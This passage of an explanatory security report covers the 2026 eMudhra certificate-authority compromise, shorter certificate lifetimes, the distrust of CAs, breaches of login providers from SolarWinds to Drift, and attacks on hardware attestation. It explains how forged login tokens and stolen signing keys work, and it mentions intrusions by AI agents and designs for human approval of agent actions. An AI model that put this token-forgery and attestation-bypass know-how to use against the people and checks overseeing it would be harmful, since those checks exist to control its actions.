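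The large browsers reacted fast. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on Saturday 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar block in Chrome. Users didn't have to install an update or restart either browser. Apple's devices followed on 19 October and Microsoft's platforms on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

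CT had already protected the same browsers during the preceding 18 months. These browsers require timestamps from CT logs, and the logs contained no certificate from any of the eight CAs, so no forger had obtained the timestamps. For the same reason, blocking the eight CAs would not cut off any legitimate website in those browsers.

Helme points out that other software, such as curl, Python, Node.js and Java, normally reads a trust list from disk and checks neither revocation nor CT. Many AI agents make requests through these tools. Developers of operating systems, programming languages and package managers each had to publish a fix, and users then had to install it. Apple fixed the built-in command-line tools on Macs only on 9 November, more than three weeks after the first report, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). Programs that nobody updates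 could keep trusting the weak keys until the CA certificates expire in 2040.

It is unclear whether anyone exploited the weak eMudhra keys. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) looked for signs of attempted exploitation after the disclosure. AiSeek's summary of that work, *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), notes that the figure counts connection attempts during one week, not attackers or victims. Some of the attempts may well have come from people testing their own systems. Nobody has a comparable count for the 18 months before the disclosure.

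### Shorter lifetimes

Browser makers also wanted certificates to expire sooner, so that a missed revocation would matter less. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the stages:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
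|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

In late 2026, certificates can be valid for at most 200 days. DigiCert, one of the largest commercial CAs, issues them for 199 days to stay safely below the limit and will shorten this to 99 days on 1 March 2027.

If someone steals a website's private key at a random moment and revocation fails, the thief can use the current certificate for half its lifetime on average. That is about 199 days under the old limit and between 23 and 24 days under the final one. The ballot text in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) also cuts the time for which a CA may rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. These limits matter when a domain changes hands, because the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it or be able to obtain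 one.

Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, reported that 25 CAs supported the change, five abstained and none opposed it. TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained, considered the last step, from 100 to 47 days, too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption. A struggling site owner might find dropping encryption easier, because browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a discreet mark in the address bar for a site with no certificate.

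Short lifetimes do little against an intruder who controls a CA, because that intruder can sign a new certificate every month. The limits also don't apply to the CAs' own certificates, which is why eMudhra's could run until 2040. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* addresses part of this problem by ending a root CA's role in identifying websites once its key is more than 15 years old. Chrome will accept at most two active website roots per CA from September 2027, according to DigiCert.

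Frequent renewal makes websites depend more on their CA staying online. Under the old limit, a CA could go offline for a month and most of its customers would not notice. With 47-day certificates, the same outage would leave many of them without a valid certificate unless they could switch to another CA in time.

### Removing small and large authorities

Since 2017, browser makers have removed CAs from their trust lists mostly for repeatedly breaking rules or handling mistakes badly. None of the cases below began with a proven break-in.

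| CA | Share of website certificates | Notice given by Chrome | Treatment of existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Over 30% in early 2015, less by 2017 | 7 months to the first cut-off, 13 to the last | Rejected in two stages |
| Entrust, 2024 | About 1% or less | About 4½ months | Accepted until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Well below 1% | 2 months | Accepted until they expire |
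| eMudhra, 2026 | Well below 1% | Hours for the eight weak keys, weeks at most for the rest | Weak keys and one root blocked; under the other root, accepted until they expire |

Symantec had allowed partner companies to issue certificates without supervising them properly. Google proposed restrictions in March 2017 and published its final plan that September. Chrome stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and the remaining ones in October 2018, about 19 months after the first proposal. In the meantime, Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a minority stake, and DigiCert reissued customers' certificates from its own systems. Chrome made an exception for intermediate CAs that Apple and Google operated under Symantec's roots.

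Even with this much warning, many site owners were late. Mozilla postponed its own last step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates. Visitors to those sites would have seen a security warning, and Mozilla judged it safer to wait until more sites had switched.

Entrust was much smaller, though its customers included banks and government bodies. In June 2024 Google said that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing years of compliance failures and unfulfilled promises to improve. Chrome's final cut-off was in mid-November, and Mozilla's was at the end of that month. Cloudflare noted that Entrust had arranged to supply customers with certificates from another CA, SSL.com. In early 2025 Entrust sold its certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. Because existing certificates remained valid,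 customers could change supplier when they next renewed.

Google applied the same method to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, announcing the decision in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* on 30 May 2025. Chrome began to reject their newly issued certificates on 1 August. Both companies' customers could keep their existing certificates for up to 13 months, so the decision was easier on website owners than the short notice suggests. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* treats the case as another example of CAs failing to learn from others' mistakes.

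eMudhra lost its place in stages. Within days of the report, Google and Mozilla removed the root behind the eight weak keys. eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it was leaving the website certificate business, which according to Greig brought in only 1% of its revenue. One other root remained. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program (2026) explained that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe. Chrome and Mozilla stopped accepting certificates issued under that root after 16 November, and Microsoft scheduled its removal from the Edge browser for the same day. eMudhra had separately revoked eight more intermediate CAs on 7 November.

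Some honest customers lost access. Jackson warned that removing the first root would make some servers unreachable for software that copies Mozilla's trust list. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public case file, links to reports that two Indian government websites, one of them a registration portal for small businesses, would not load.

### DigiCert's mass revocation of July 2024

Customers can also make it hard for a CA to follow the rules. After finding a small error in one of its methods for checking who controls a domain, DigiCert announced on 29 July 2024 that it would revoke about 83,000 certificates belonging to some 6,800 customers within 24 hours, as industry rules required.

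Under this method, the customer creates a DNS record containing a random code from DigiCert. The code has to begin with an underscore, which ordinary website names can't contain. Some services let users choose names under the service's own domain. Without the underscore, a user could register the random code as one of these names and might then appear to control the whole domain. Since 2019, DigiCert's software had left out the underscore in some cases. Nobody reported any abuse.

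Many customers could not install new certificates within a day, and some ran hospitals, telecoms networks or other critical services. Alegeus, a US company that handles healthcare payments, obtained a temporary court order against the revocation. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August. The delay was probably harmless because an attack was so unlikely. But the customers who needed more time would have been just as unprepared if someone had stolen DigiCert's keys, and a court order would not have protected their users.

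Let's Encrypt had faced a similar choice in March 2020, when a software error affected about three million certificates. It revoked more than half of them by the deadline but left over a million in place to avoid breaking the websites that still used them.

### Whether some authorities are too big to fail

Researchers had predicted this kind of problem. In *Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014), Arnbak, Asghari and colleagues argued that the certificate market gives CAs weak incentives to be secure. A website owner gains little by paying for a careful CA, because an attacker can obtain a certificate for the same website from a careless one. CAs can hide their security failures, and the damage falls mostly on customers and users. Browser makers could in theory punish a bad CA by removing it, but removing one of the largest would cut users off from too much of the web. If CAs and their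 customers expect browsers to hold back, being large helps a CA attract customers.

*PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) also noted that revoking the root certificate of a CA such as Comodo, now called Sectigo, would have prevented secure connections to a significant part of the internet. It proposed that certificates issued before a compromise stay valid and only later ones fail, with both certificates and revocations recorded in public hash trees.

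Browsers have since used a simpler form of this idea to enforce cut-off dates when they phase out a CA. Chrome uses the earliest CT timestamp in a certificate to decide whether it predates the cut-off. The CA writes the issue date and could falsify it, as WoSign did in 2016 to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. The timestamps come from independent logs, so a CA would need the log operators' help to backdate them.

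The method could also limit the damage from a stolen CA key, provided that investigators can tell when the key was stolen. If they set the cut-off too late, certificates forged between the theft and the cut-off remain valid, although site owners can look for them in the logs. Software that doesn't check timestamps must either keep trusting the CA or drop it entirely, which is why removing eMudhra's first root made some servers unreachable.

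The browsers' record is a partial answer to the objection. Symantec was one of the largest CAs in the world and browsers still stopped trusting it, which should make the threat of removal credible to any CA that breaks the rules for years. However, removing Symantec took 19 months, and another large company had to take over its customers. The CAs that browsers cut off within days or weeks, DigiNotar and eMudhra, were small. No browser maker has yet had to drop a large CA overnight because an attacker was using its keys.

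Such an emergency might now be harder to handle, because by most counts Let's Encrypt issues more than half of all website certificates. Most of its customers renew automatically, through a protocol that several other CAs also support, so many could switch by changing a few settings. But the other CAs would then have to verify hundreds of millions of domain names and issue certificates for them within days, and nobody has tested whether they could.

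## Attacks on login providers, from SolarWinds to Okta and after

The browser makers' reforms covered website certificates but not logins. In the same years, companies were handing the job of identifying their staff to a few outside services. An early attack came in 2011, the year of the DigiNotar breach, when a hacking group stole secret keys from the US company RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the security industry links that theft to the Chinese group that used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email in 2023.

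### How a forged login works

When an employee opens the company's email service, the identity provider checks her password and perhaps a second proof, such as a code or a hardware key, then sends the service a signed login token. In plain language, the token might read, "This is Anna Berg of Example Ltd. She used a password and a hardware key at 09:02. This token is valid only for the email service, until 10:02." After accepting the login token, the email service gives her browser a session token, a long string that the browser sends with every click so that she doesn't have to log in again.

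Sophos' *Microsoft hit by storm season* explains that the signature saves the provider from having to share a constantly changing list of genuine tokens with every service. But without such a list, the service can't look up a token to see whether it is forged.

Someone who steals the signing key can therefore forge Anna's token without visiting the login page. The thief doesn't need her password or hardware key, because he can write in the token that she used them. Changing her password makes no difference, and the provider has no record of a login. The US National Security Agency's warning *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes intruders using stolen keys to impersonate any user the system could log in. To stop them, the provider has to replace the key and get every service to reject the old one.

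A stolen session token is much less useful to a thief. It gives access to one user's session until the session expires or somebody cancels it, and the thief can't use it to create more tokens.

### SolarWinds and the keys of individual organisations

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that monitors an organisation's network. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019. In February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds distributed with Orion updates from late March to early June. SolarWinds signed the file with its genuine software-signing certificate, so it would pass signature checks on customers' computers. The code waited about two weeks, then contacted the intruders, who decided whether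 the customer was worth pursuing. The US government attributes the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders then compromised fewer than 100 of them, and a White House official said nine federal agencies were compromised.

The intruders entered victims' networks through Orion, but many victims kept their email in Microsoft's cloud. These organisations often ran an identity provider on their own premises and had configured Microsoft's cloud to accept its tokens. As Microsoft (2020) described, the intruders used administrator rights to obtain the organisation's token-signing certificate and its private key. They could then forge tokens for any existing user, including the most privileged. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity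 agency, noted that intruders targeted the mailboxes of IT staff and of the people responding to the break-in. It therefore advised victims to discuss the investigation outside their normal systems.

Replacing the stolen key did not necessarily get the intruders out. CISA believed that in at least one case they had registered a new login system with the victim's cloud service, in effect adding their own issuer to the victim's trust list. They also attached extra credentials to existing cloud applications, and these kept working even if the victim replaced the key.

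CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* recommended looking for forged tokens by checking for users who had entered a cloud service without a matching record at the identity provider. CISA's original alert listed other signs, such as a token valid for 24 hours when most organisations use one hour, or a token used at the exact moment it was created. These checks required good logs from both the login server and the cloud service. Microsoft's cloud recorded access to individual emails only for customers with certain licences, and GAO found that federal agencies had preserved evidence unevenly.

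The campaign went undetected for at least eight months. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* credits the discovery to FireEye, a security company that found the intruders in its own network in November 2020. GAO later warned that the intruders might still have hidden access to some victims.

The NSA said these attacks did not reveal a flaw in the design of shared logins, because they always depend on the security of the component that signs. This is accurate, but the danger was not new. Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes a fuller version of the agency's warning, which dates the forgery technique to 2017 or earlier.

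Each login server could vouch only for its own organisation's users, which limited the harm. The intruders needed to steal a separate key for each organisation where they wanted to forge logins.

### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, using tokens signed with a single Microsoft key. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

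The fullest public account comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that examined major incidents. The board found that the key, combined with a flaw in Microsoft's software, could open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets to avoid detection.

#### Why one key opened so many mailboxes

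Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Business customers used a separate identity provider with its own keys, and their mailboxes should have rejected anything signed with a consumer key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why they didn't. In 2018 the company began publishing both systems' public keys in one place for applications that served both kinds of user. Each application then had to check that the key matched the type of account. Microsoft gave developers a software library that checked the signature but not the kind of key. When its email developers adopted the combined list in 2022, they assumed that the library checked both, so company and government mailboxes accepted signatures made with the consumer key.

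The key should also have been out of use by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the procedure contributed to a large cloud outage. It had no automatic system to alert the responsible staff to the age of active keys. DigiCert's customers later resisted a mass revocation for a similar reason: replacing credentials can lock out legitimate users immediately, while it is easy to put off dealing with the danger of keeping them.

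#### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023, security staff at the State Department saw something odd in their email systems. The next day, a rule they had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft could switch on the log for those victims afterwards, but could not recover earlier records because it had not collected them.

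Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices. On its advice, British investigators needlessly spent two days collecting victims' devices. Ten days after the State Department's call, Microsoft's staff discovered that the tokens carried a valid Microsoft signature but had not come from Microsoft's identity system.

The repair was quick by comparison. By 3 July, Microsoft had disabled the key, cleared the credentials derived from it, closed the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. Microsoft controlled both the email service and the identity provider, so it didn't have to wait for thousands of independent relying parties to act. The intruders soon switched to phishing, which suggests the forged tokens had stopped working.

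The investigators also had an advantage over those at DigiNotar, because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the 2016 key and any token signed with it had to be a forgery. This let Microsoft trace the intruders' activity with some confidence, although it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days and the attack may have begun before the official date of 15 May.

Warning the victims went less well. Some mistook Microsoft's messages for spam. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, suspected that an email telling him to change his password was fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. The FBI explained what had happened a month later. A new password could not have kept out someone with the signing key.

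#### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft never established how or when the group obtained the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 the company gave a probable explanation. In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a file that accidentally contained the key, and staff then moved the file to a less protected network, where the group could have reached it through an engineer's account.

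Microsoft had not found any such file containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key leaked through some operational error and that the group found it through the engineer's account. The group did break into Microsoft's network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft had acquired, but no direct evidence connects that break-in to the key.

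Microsoft could cancel the stolen key, but without knowing how the intruders had obtained it, the company could not be sure that it had blocked their route or that they had not taken other keys. The security company Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many more types of application than Microsoft had first indicated, including some run by other companies. Microsoft found no sign that the group had used it outside Exchange Online.

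The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It supported these conclusions by comparing Microsoft with its competitors. Google had redesigned its logins after an attack in 2009, and where possible it recorded every token it issued in a database, so that it would reject any token missing from the database, even one with a valid signature. Oracle gave each customer its own keys. Amazon's cloud service required a separate signature for each request, valid only for that action.

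These measures would have stopped the attack or limited its reach. However, the Board noted that Google's database can't protect outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider, because those services check the signature without access to the provider's records. The database therefore works best where the issuer and the relying party belong to the same company.

Microsoft later reported that it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules and automated key replacement. The modules make a key much harder to copy, but they don't stop an intruder who can send them signing requests, as happened at DigiNotar.

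### Okta's contractor in 2022

Okta is an American company whose main business is verifying the identities of other companies' users. Its two best-known breaches began in customer support. Support staff need some access to customers' accounts to solve problems, and they usually work outside the heavily protected systems that hold the signing keys.

In January 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ took over the workstation of a support engineer at Sitel, an Okta contractor. Okta noticed an attempt to add a new login method to the engineer's account and suspended the account. It did not tell its customers, who learned of the breach in March when Lapsus$ posted screenshots online. Okta first said the incident might have affected up to 366 customers. Its final investigation found that the intruder had controlled the workstation for 25 minutes and looked into two customers' accounts, but had not managed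 to reset any passwords.

In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) credit Cloudflare's hardware keys with stopping the 2022 attack. Such keys do protect against a support worker who resets a password, because the new password alone won't open the account. But if Okta's final findings are right, the intruder never reset any customer's password, so the attack did not really test the keys.

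### Okta's support files in 2023

The 2023 breach lasted much longer. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, traces it to a service account, an account used by software rather than a person. An employee had logged in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Bradbury thought someone had most likely broken into the employee's Google account or personal device.

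From 28 September to 17 October 2023, the intruder could open files that customers had attached to support requests. Some were HAR files, which record everything a browser sends and receives and help engineers reproduce a fault. These recordings also contain session tokens unless the customer removes them first. The intruder obtained files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers, and used session tokens from the files to hijack sessions at five of them.

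#### Three weeks of warnings

Customers noticed almost at once. On 29 September an employee of the password manager company 1Password received an email confirming a request they had not made for a list of the company's Okta administrators. According to *Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach* (Sanabria, 2024), 1Password was assured that nobody had gained unauthorised access on Okta's side, so it concentrated on the employee's laptop.

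An intruder attacked BeyondTrust, another security company, on 2 October, minutes after it had sent Okta a HAR file. BeyondTrust's rules kept the intruder out of the administrators' web page but did not apply to Okta's API, where the intruder used the same session token to create a hidden account. BeyondTrust removed the account and told Okta that the problem was probably in Okta's support system.

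| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | The intruder gains access to Okta's support files |
| 29 September | 1Password reports suspicious activity to Okta |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust reports an attack |
| 12 October | A third customer reports suspicious activity |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust gives Okta an internet address that the intruder used |
| 16 October | Okta traces the address to the misused service account |
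| 17 October | Okta disables the account and cancels the session tokens it knows the intruder has seen |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects an intruder and contacts Okta |
| 19 October | Okta finds more stolen files and informs its customers |
| 20 October | Okta publishes a security advisory |

Okta had been investigating since the first report, but it was searching the wrong records. Its support system logs one type of event when someone opens a file from within a support request and another when someone goes directly to the list of all files, as the intruder had. For 14 days Okta's staff checked only the first type, until the address from BeyondTrust led them to the second. Duo's *Okta* also notes that Okta did not confirm a breach of its own systems until 19 October, after receiving reports from several customers.

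#### Why Cloudflare contained the damage

A stolen token can still work after the original break-in has ended, as happened at Cloudflare. Okta disabled the service account on 17 October, but the next day the intruder entered Cloudflare's Okta system with a token from a support file. Okta's first round of cancellations had missed some tokens because its logs lacked the intruder's final hours of activity. The token used against Cloudflare was probably among those that Okta found and cancelled on 19 October.

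The token belonged to an open session with administrator rights. The intruder got into two employee accounts but did not reach customers' data. Hardware keys did not help this time because the employee had already logged in. According to Zaman and colleagues, the damage was limited because Cloudflare's security team detected the activity the same day, more than 24 hours before hearing from Okta, and because its production network made its own checks rather than relying on Okta's login alone.

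Cloudflare disclosed in February 2024 that it had not fully contained the breach. In October 2023 the intruder had also taken one access token and three service-account passwords, which Cloudflare failed to replace because it believed they were unused. In November the intruder used them to access Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and some of its source code. Cloudflare shut the intruder out within about ten days and then replaced more than 5,000 credentials as a precaution.

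#### The later disclosure

Okta's estimate of the damage grew as well. In late November, Bradbury (2023) disclosed in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that on 28 September the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. This affected all customers of Okta's main products except some US government users on a separate system. Okta's staff had recreated the report with a filter switched on during their first investigation. They noticed the mistake because the intruder's file was larger than theirs.

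For 99.6% of the people on the list, the only contact details were a name and an email address. But many administered their company's logins, so the list was useful to anyone planning to deceive them. Bradbury noted that 94% of customers already required administrators to use more than a password. After the breach, Okta added an option that requires administrators to log in again when their network changes, so that a stolen session token is harder to use from elsewhere.

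Okta said the intruder had not affected its production login service. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 breach is known to have exposed its core signing keys. The 2023 intruder had to find a customer who had recently uploaded a recording that still contained a token, then use the token before it expired. With signing keys, the intruder could have chosen victims freely.

### The Entra flaw of 2025

In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to impersonate users across organisations that use Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. He tested each step only in his own accounts, and nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack.

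Microsoft's services used special tokens to act on a user's behalf when exchanging data with each other. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that an old service for managing user accounts accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. Someone with a token from a private test account could have become an administrator at almost any other organisation, and then reached its email and files. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates its severity at 10 out of 10.

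An attacker would not have needed to steal a signing key. The signature was genuine, but the service failed to check whom the signature allowed its holder to impersonate. Two years earlier, Microsoft's email software had a similar flaw in how it handled consumer and business keys.

The special tokens also lacked most of the usual protections. Microsoft kept no log when it issued them, nobody could cancel them during the 24 hours they were valid, and they bypassed customers' own login rules. An intruder could have read an organisation's list of users and its settings without leaving any record in that organisation. Any changes the intruder made would normally have left a record, but under a real administrator's name.

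Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal data. That is evidence against large-scale attacks, but weaker evidence against someone quietly reading user lists, because there were so few records to examine.

Mollema thought the attack would probably not have worked from Microsoft's public cloud against its national clouds, because these have their own signing keys. He had no access to a national cloud to test this. If he is right, the separate keys would have limited the attack's reach despite the faulty check.

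### The tokens in the Drift chat service

A month later, intruders exploited Drift, an AI chat service that held other companies' access tokens. Drift answers questions from visitors to a company's website. To pass potential buyers to the sales team, it needs access to the company's customer records, which many companies keep with the software provider Salesforce. The company approves the connection once, and Salesforce gives Drift a token that lets it fetch records at any time without a person logging in.

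Salesloft, which owns Drift, said that intruders had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens stored there. Google's security researchers found that the intruders used those tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, after most of the copying had taken place.

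The intruders searched the data for more credentials. Customers often paste passwords and keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

Drift had collected valid tokens from hundreds of organisations in one place, so the theft spread almost as if an issuer had failed, even though Drift was not an issuer and Salesforce's signing systems remained intact. Passwords and hardware keys offered no protection, because no person logs in when one program fetches data from another. The intruders also tried to use Okta's token, but failed because Okta had configured its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved internet addresses.

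### Attacks on logins in 2026

Apart from intrusions by AI agents, the attacks on logins reported in autumn 2026 mostly targeted the customers of identity providers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) describes attackers who reused stolen tokens and registered 48 devices of their own with victims' Entra systems. A registered device can let an intruder back in after the token expires. The attackers took over little more than one account per organisation on average, as one would expect from stealing tokens one at a time.

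In November, *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026) reported a campaign in which an attacker used valid credentials and Entra ID to reach the clients of companies that manage other organisations' IT. As with Okta's contractor, one supplier's access let the attacker reach several customers.

Better login methods have also given attackers a new pretext. Passkeys replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, which a fake website can't capture in the usual way. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as the theme of their deception, added their own login methods to victims' accounts and then went through email and shared files. *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says* (Geller,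 2026) reports that Okta still recommends phishing-resistant login methods as a basic defence. That recommendation is sound, but the process for adding or replacing a login method needs equal protection.

No theft of a major identity provider's signing key appears to have become public in 2026, but this doesn't prove that none took place. Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key for about a month before anyone noticed, and may have had it for two years.

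### How far each breach spread

| Case | What the intruders obtained | Who noticed first | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Signing keys of individual organisations | FireEye, one of the victims | Fewer than 100 SolarWinds customers, not all of which lost a signing key |
| Okta, 2022 | A contractor's workstation | Okta | Two customers |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key of the provider | The US State Department | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
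| Okta, 2023 | Support files, some with session tokens | 1Password | Files of 134 customers, hijacked sessions at five, contact details from nearly all |
| Entra flaw, 2025 | Nothing, as far as is known | An outside researcher | No known victims, but almost every customer was at risk |
| Drift, 2025 | Access tokens for customers' data | Not clear from public accounts | Possibly more than 700 organisations |

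The number of victims is a poor measure of how dangerous a breach was. The intruders who breached Drift reached far more organisations than Storm-0558 did, although Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox in Exchange Online. As spies, Storm-0558 had reason to be selective, while the Drift intruders copied whatever they could. A criminal group with Microsoft's key might have been less selective.

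Customers or outsiders often noticed the attacks before the provider did, and they tended to be unusually good at detecting them. The State Department had paid for better logs and written its own alarms, and FireEye, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare all sell security products. An ordinary company might have missed the same signs. There is also no public log of logins equivalent to Certificate Transparency. Such a log would be enormous and would reveal who uses which service and when, so the evidence of a forged token stays in private logs at the provider and the service that accepted it.

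Identity providers can replace a stolen key within hours or days, because services usually fetch a provider's current public keys over the internet. Certificate authorities (CAs) are harder to replace, because browsers and operating systems store the keys of root CAs for years. Microsoft could therefore recover without cutting off its honest customers, which DigiNotar could not do. But replacing the key works only if the provider discovers the theft and still controls where it publishes its keys. An intruder who controlled that place could publish a new key, and services would accept it automatically.

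Nobody removed Microsoft or Okta from a trust list after these breaches. No organisation could have done so for all customers, the way a browser maker can distrust a CA for all its users, because each customer chooses its own identity provider and connects its applications to it one by one. Changing providers can take months, since a company has to reconnect every application and enrol its staff again, whereas a website owner can often switch to a certificate from another CA in minutes. During an emergency, most customers can therefore only wait for the provider to fix its systems.

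## When hardware attestation was broken, 2018 to 2026

A stolen login token works on the thief's computer as well as on the employee's, because the receiving service has no reliable information about the machine or program presenting it. Attestation, a signed report of what a machine is running, could provide that information. A bank, for example, might admit only AI agents whose hardware confirms that they run an approved program. But the bank would be relying on a signature from a machine it doesn't control, and since 2018 researchers have repeatedly extracted the keys that produce such signatures. Phone owners also trade leaked keys to get modified phones past attestation checks.

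### From the chip to the relying party

On servers, attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, hardware that shields a program and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, including its administrator. Intel's SGX protects small areas of memory called enclaves. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. Nvidia offers similar protection for the chips that run AI models.

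If the bank wants to check an agent on such a server, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer certifies this key, in a chain that ends at its own root.
2. The bank's verifier sends the server a random number, which the report has to contain. As *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, this stops an attacker from reusing a report made before the machine was corrupted.
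3. The hardware measures the agent's program as it loads, by computing a hash of it.
4. The chip signs a report with the measurement, the random number and details of its own built-in software.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, and looks up whether the built-in software has the latest security fixes.
6. The bank compares the measurement with the value for the program it approved.

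The bank can run the verifier and choose the approved value itself, but it depends on the manufacturer for everything else. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the manufacturer knows each chip's signing key or the secret behind it. For AMD servers, the certificates come from AMD's Key Distribution Service. For Intel servers, every verifier ultimately relies on a single Intel root, according to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), an article from the security company Fortanix. If the bank uses an outside service to do the checking, such as the one Microsoft runs in its cloud, it depends on that company too.

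Intel also signs the list of security fixes used in the fifth step. Several versions of the list were valid at once, usually no more than six weeks apart, but after a round of fixes in November 2024, Intel kept an outdated version valid for 12 months. A cloud company could therefore postpone the fixes for a year without any break-in, and a verifier that relied only on Intel's root couldn't tell. Fortanix had reported the weakness in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing numbers that let verifiers require a recent list.

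On Android phones, Google holds most of these roles, even for phones that other companies make. It owns the root, publishes the list of revoked keys and runs a service called Play Integrity, which assesses a phone and signs the verdict. Designs for controlling AI agents already rely on this system. *I-HITL* (2026) describes a phone app that lets a person approve an agent's actions, and each approval needs a fresh verdict from Google. *Aegon* (2026) proposes that agents on phones sign receipts for the web pages they read, using keys whose certificates lead back to Google.

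### Foreshadow and SGAxe

In January 2018 two research teams independently told Intel about a flaw in SGX. Processors save time by starting on instructions before checking whether they are allowed, and traces of this early work revealed the contents of enclaves. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used the flaw to extract the keys with which Intel's own enclave signed attestations for all the others on a machine. They then forged reports that a remote party accepted as proof of a genuine enclave, although the code was running outside SGX under the researchers' complete control. The attack ran entirely in software and left no trace in typical logs.

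To protect privacy, Intel had designed SGX reports so that nobody could link one to the machine that signed it. This made the loss worse, because a verifier couldn't pick out the reports made with a stolen key. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that a single compromised machine was enough to "erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem".

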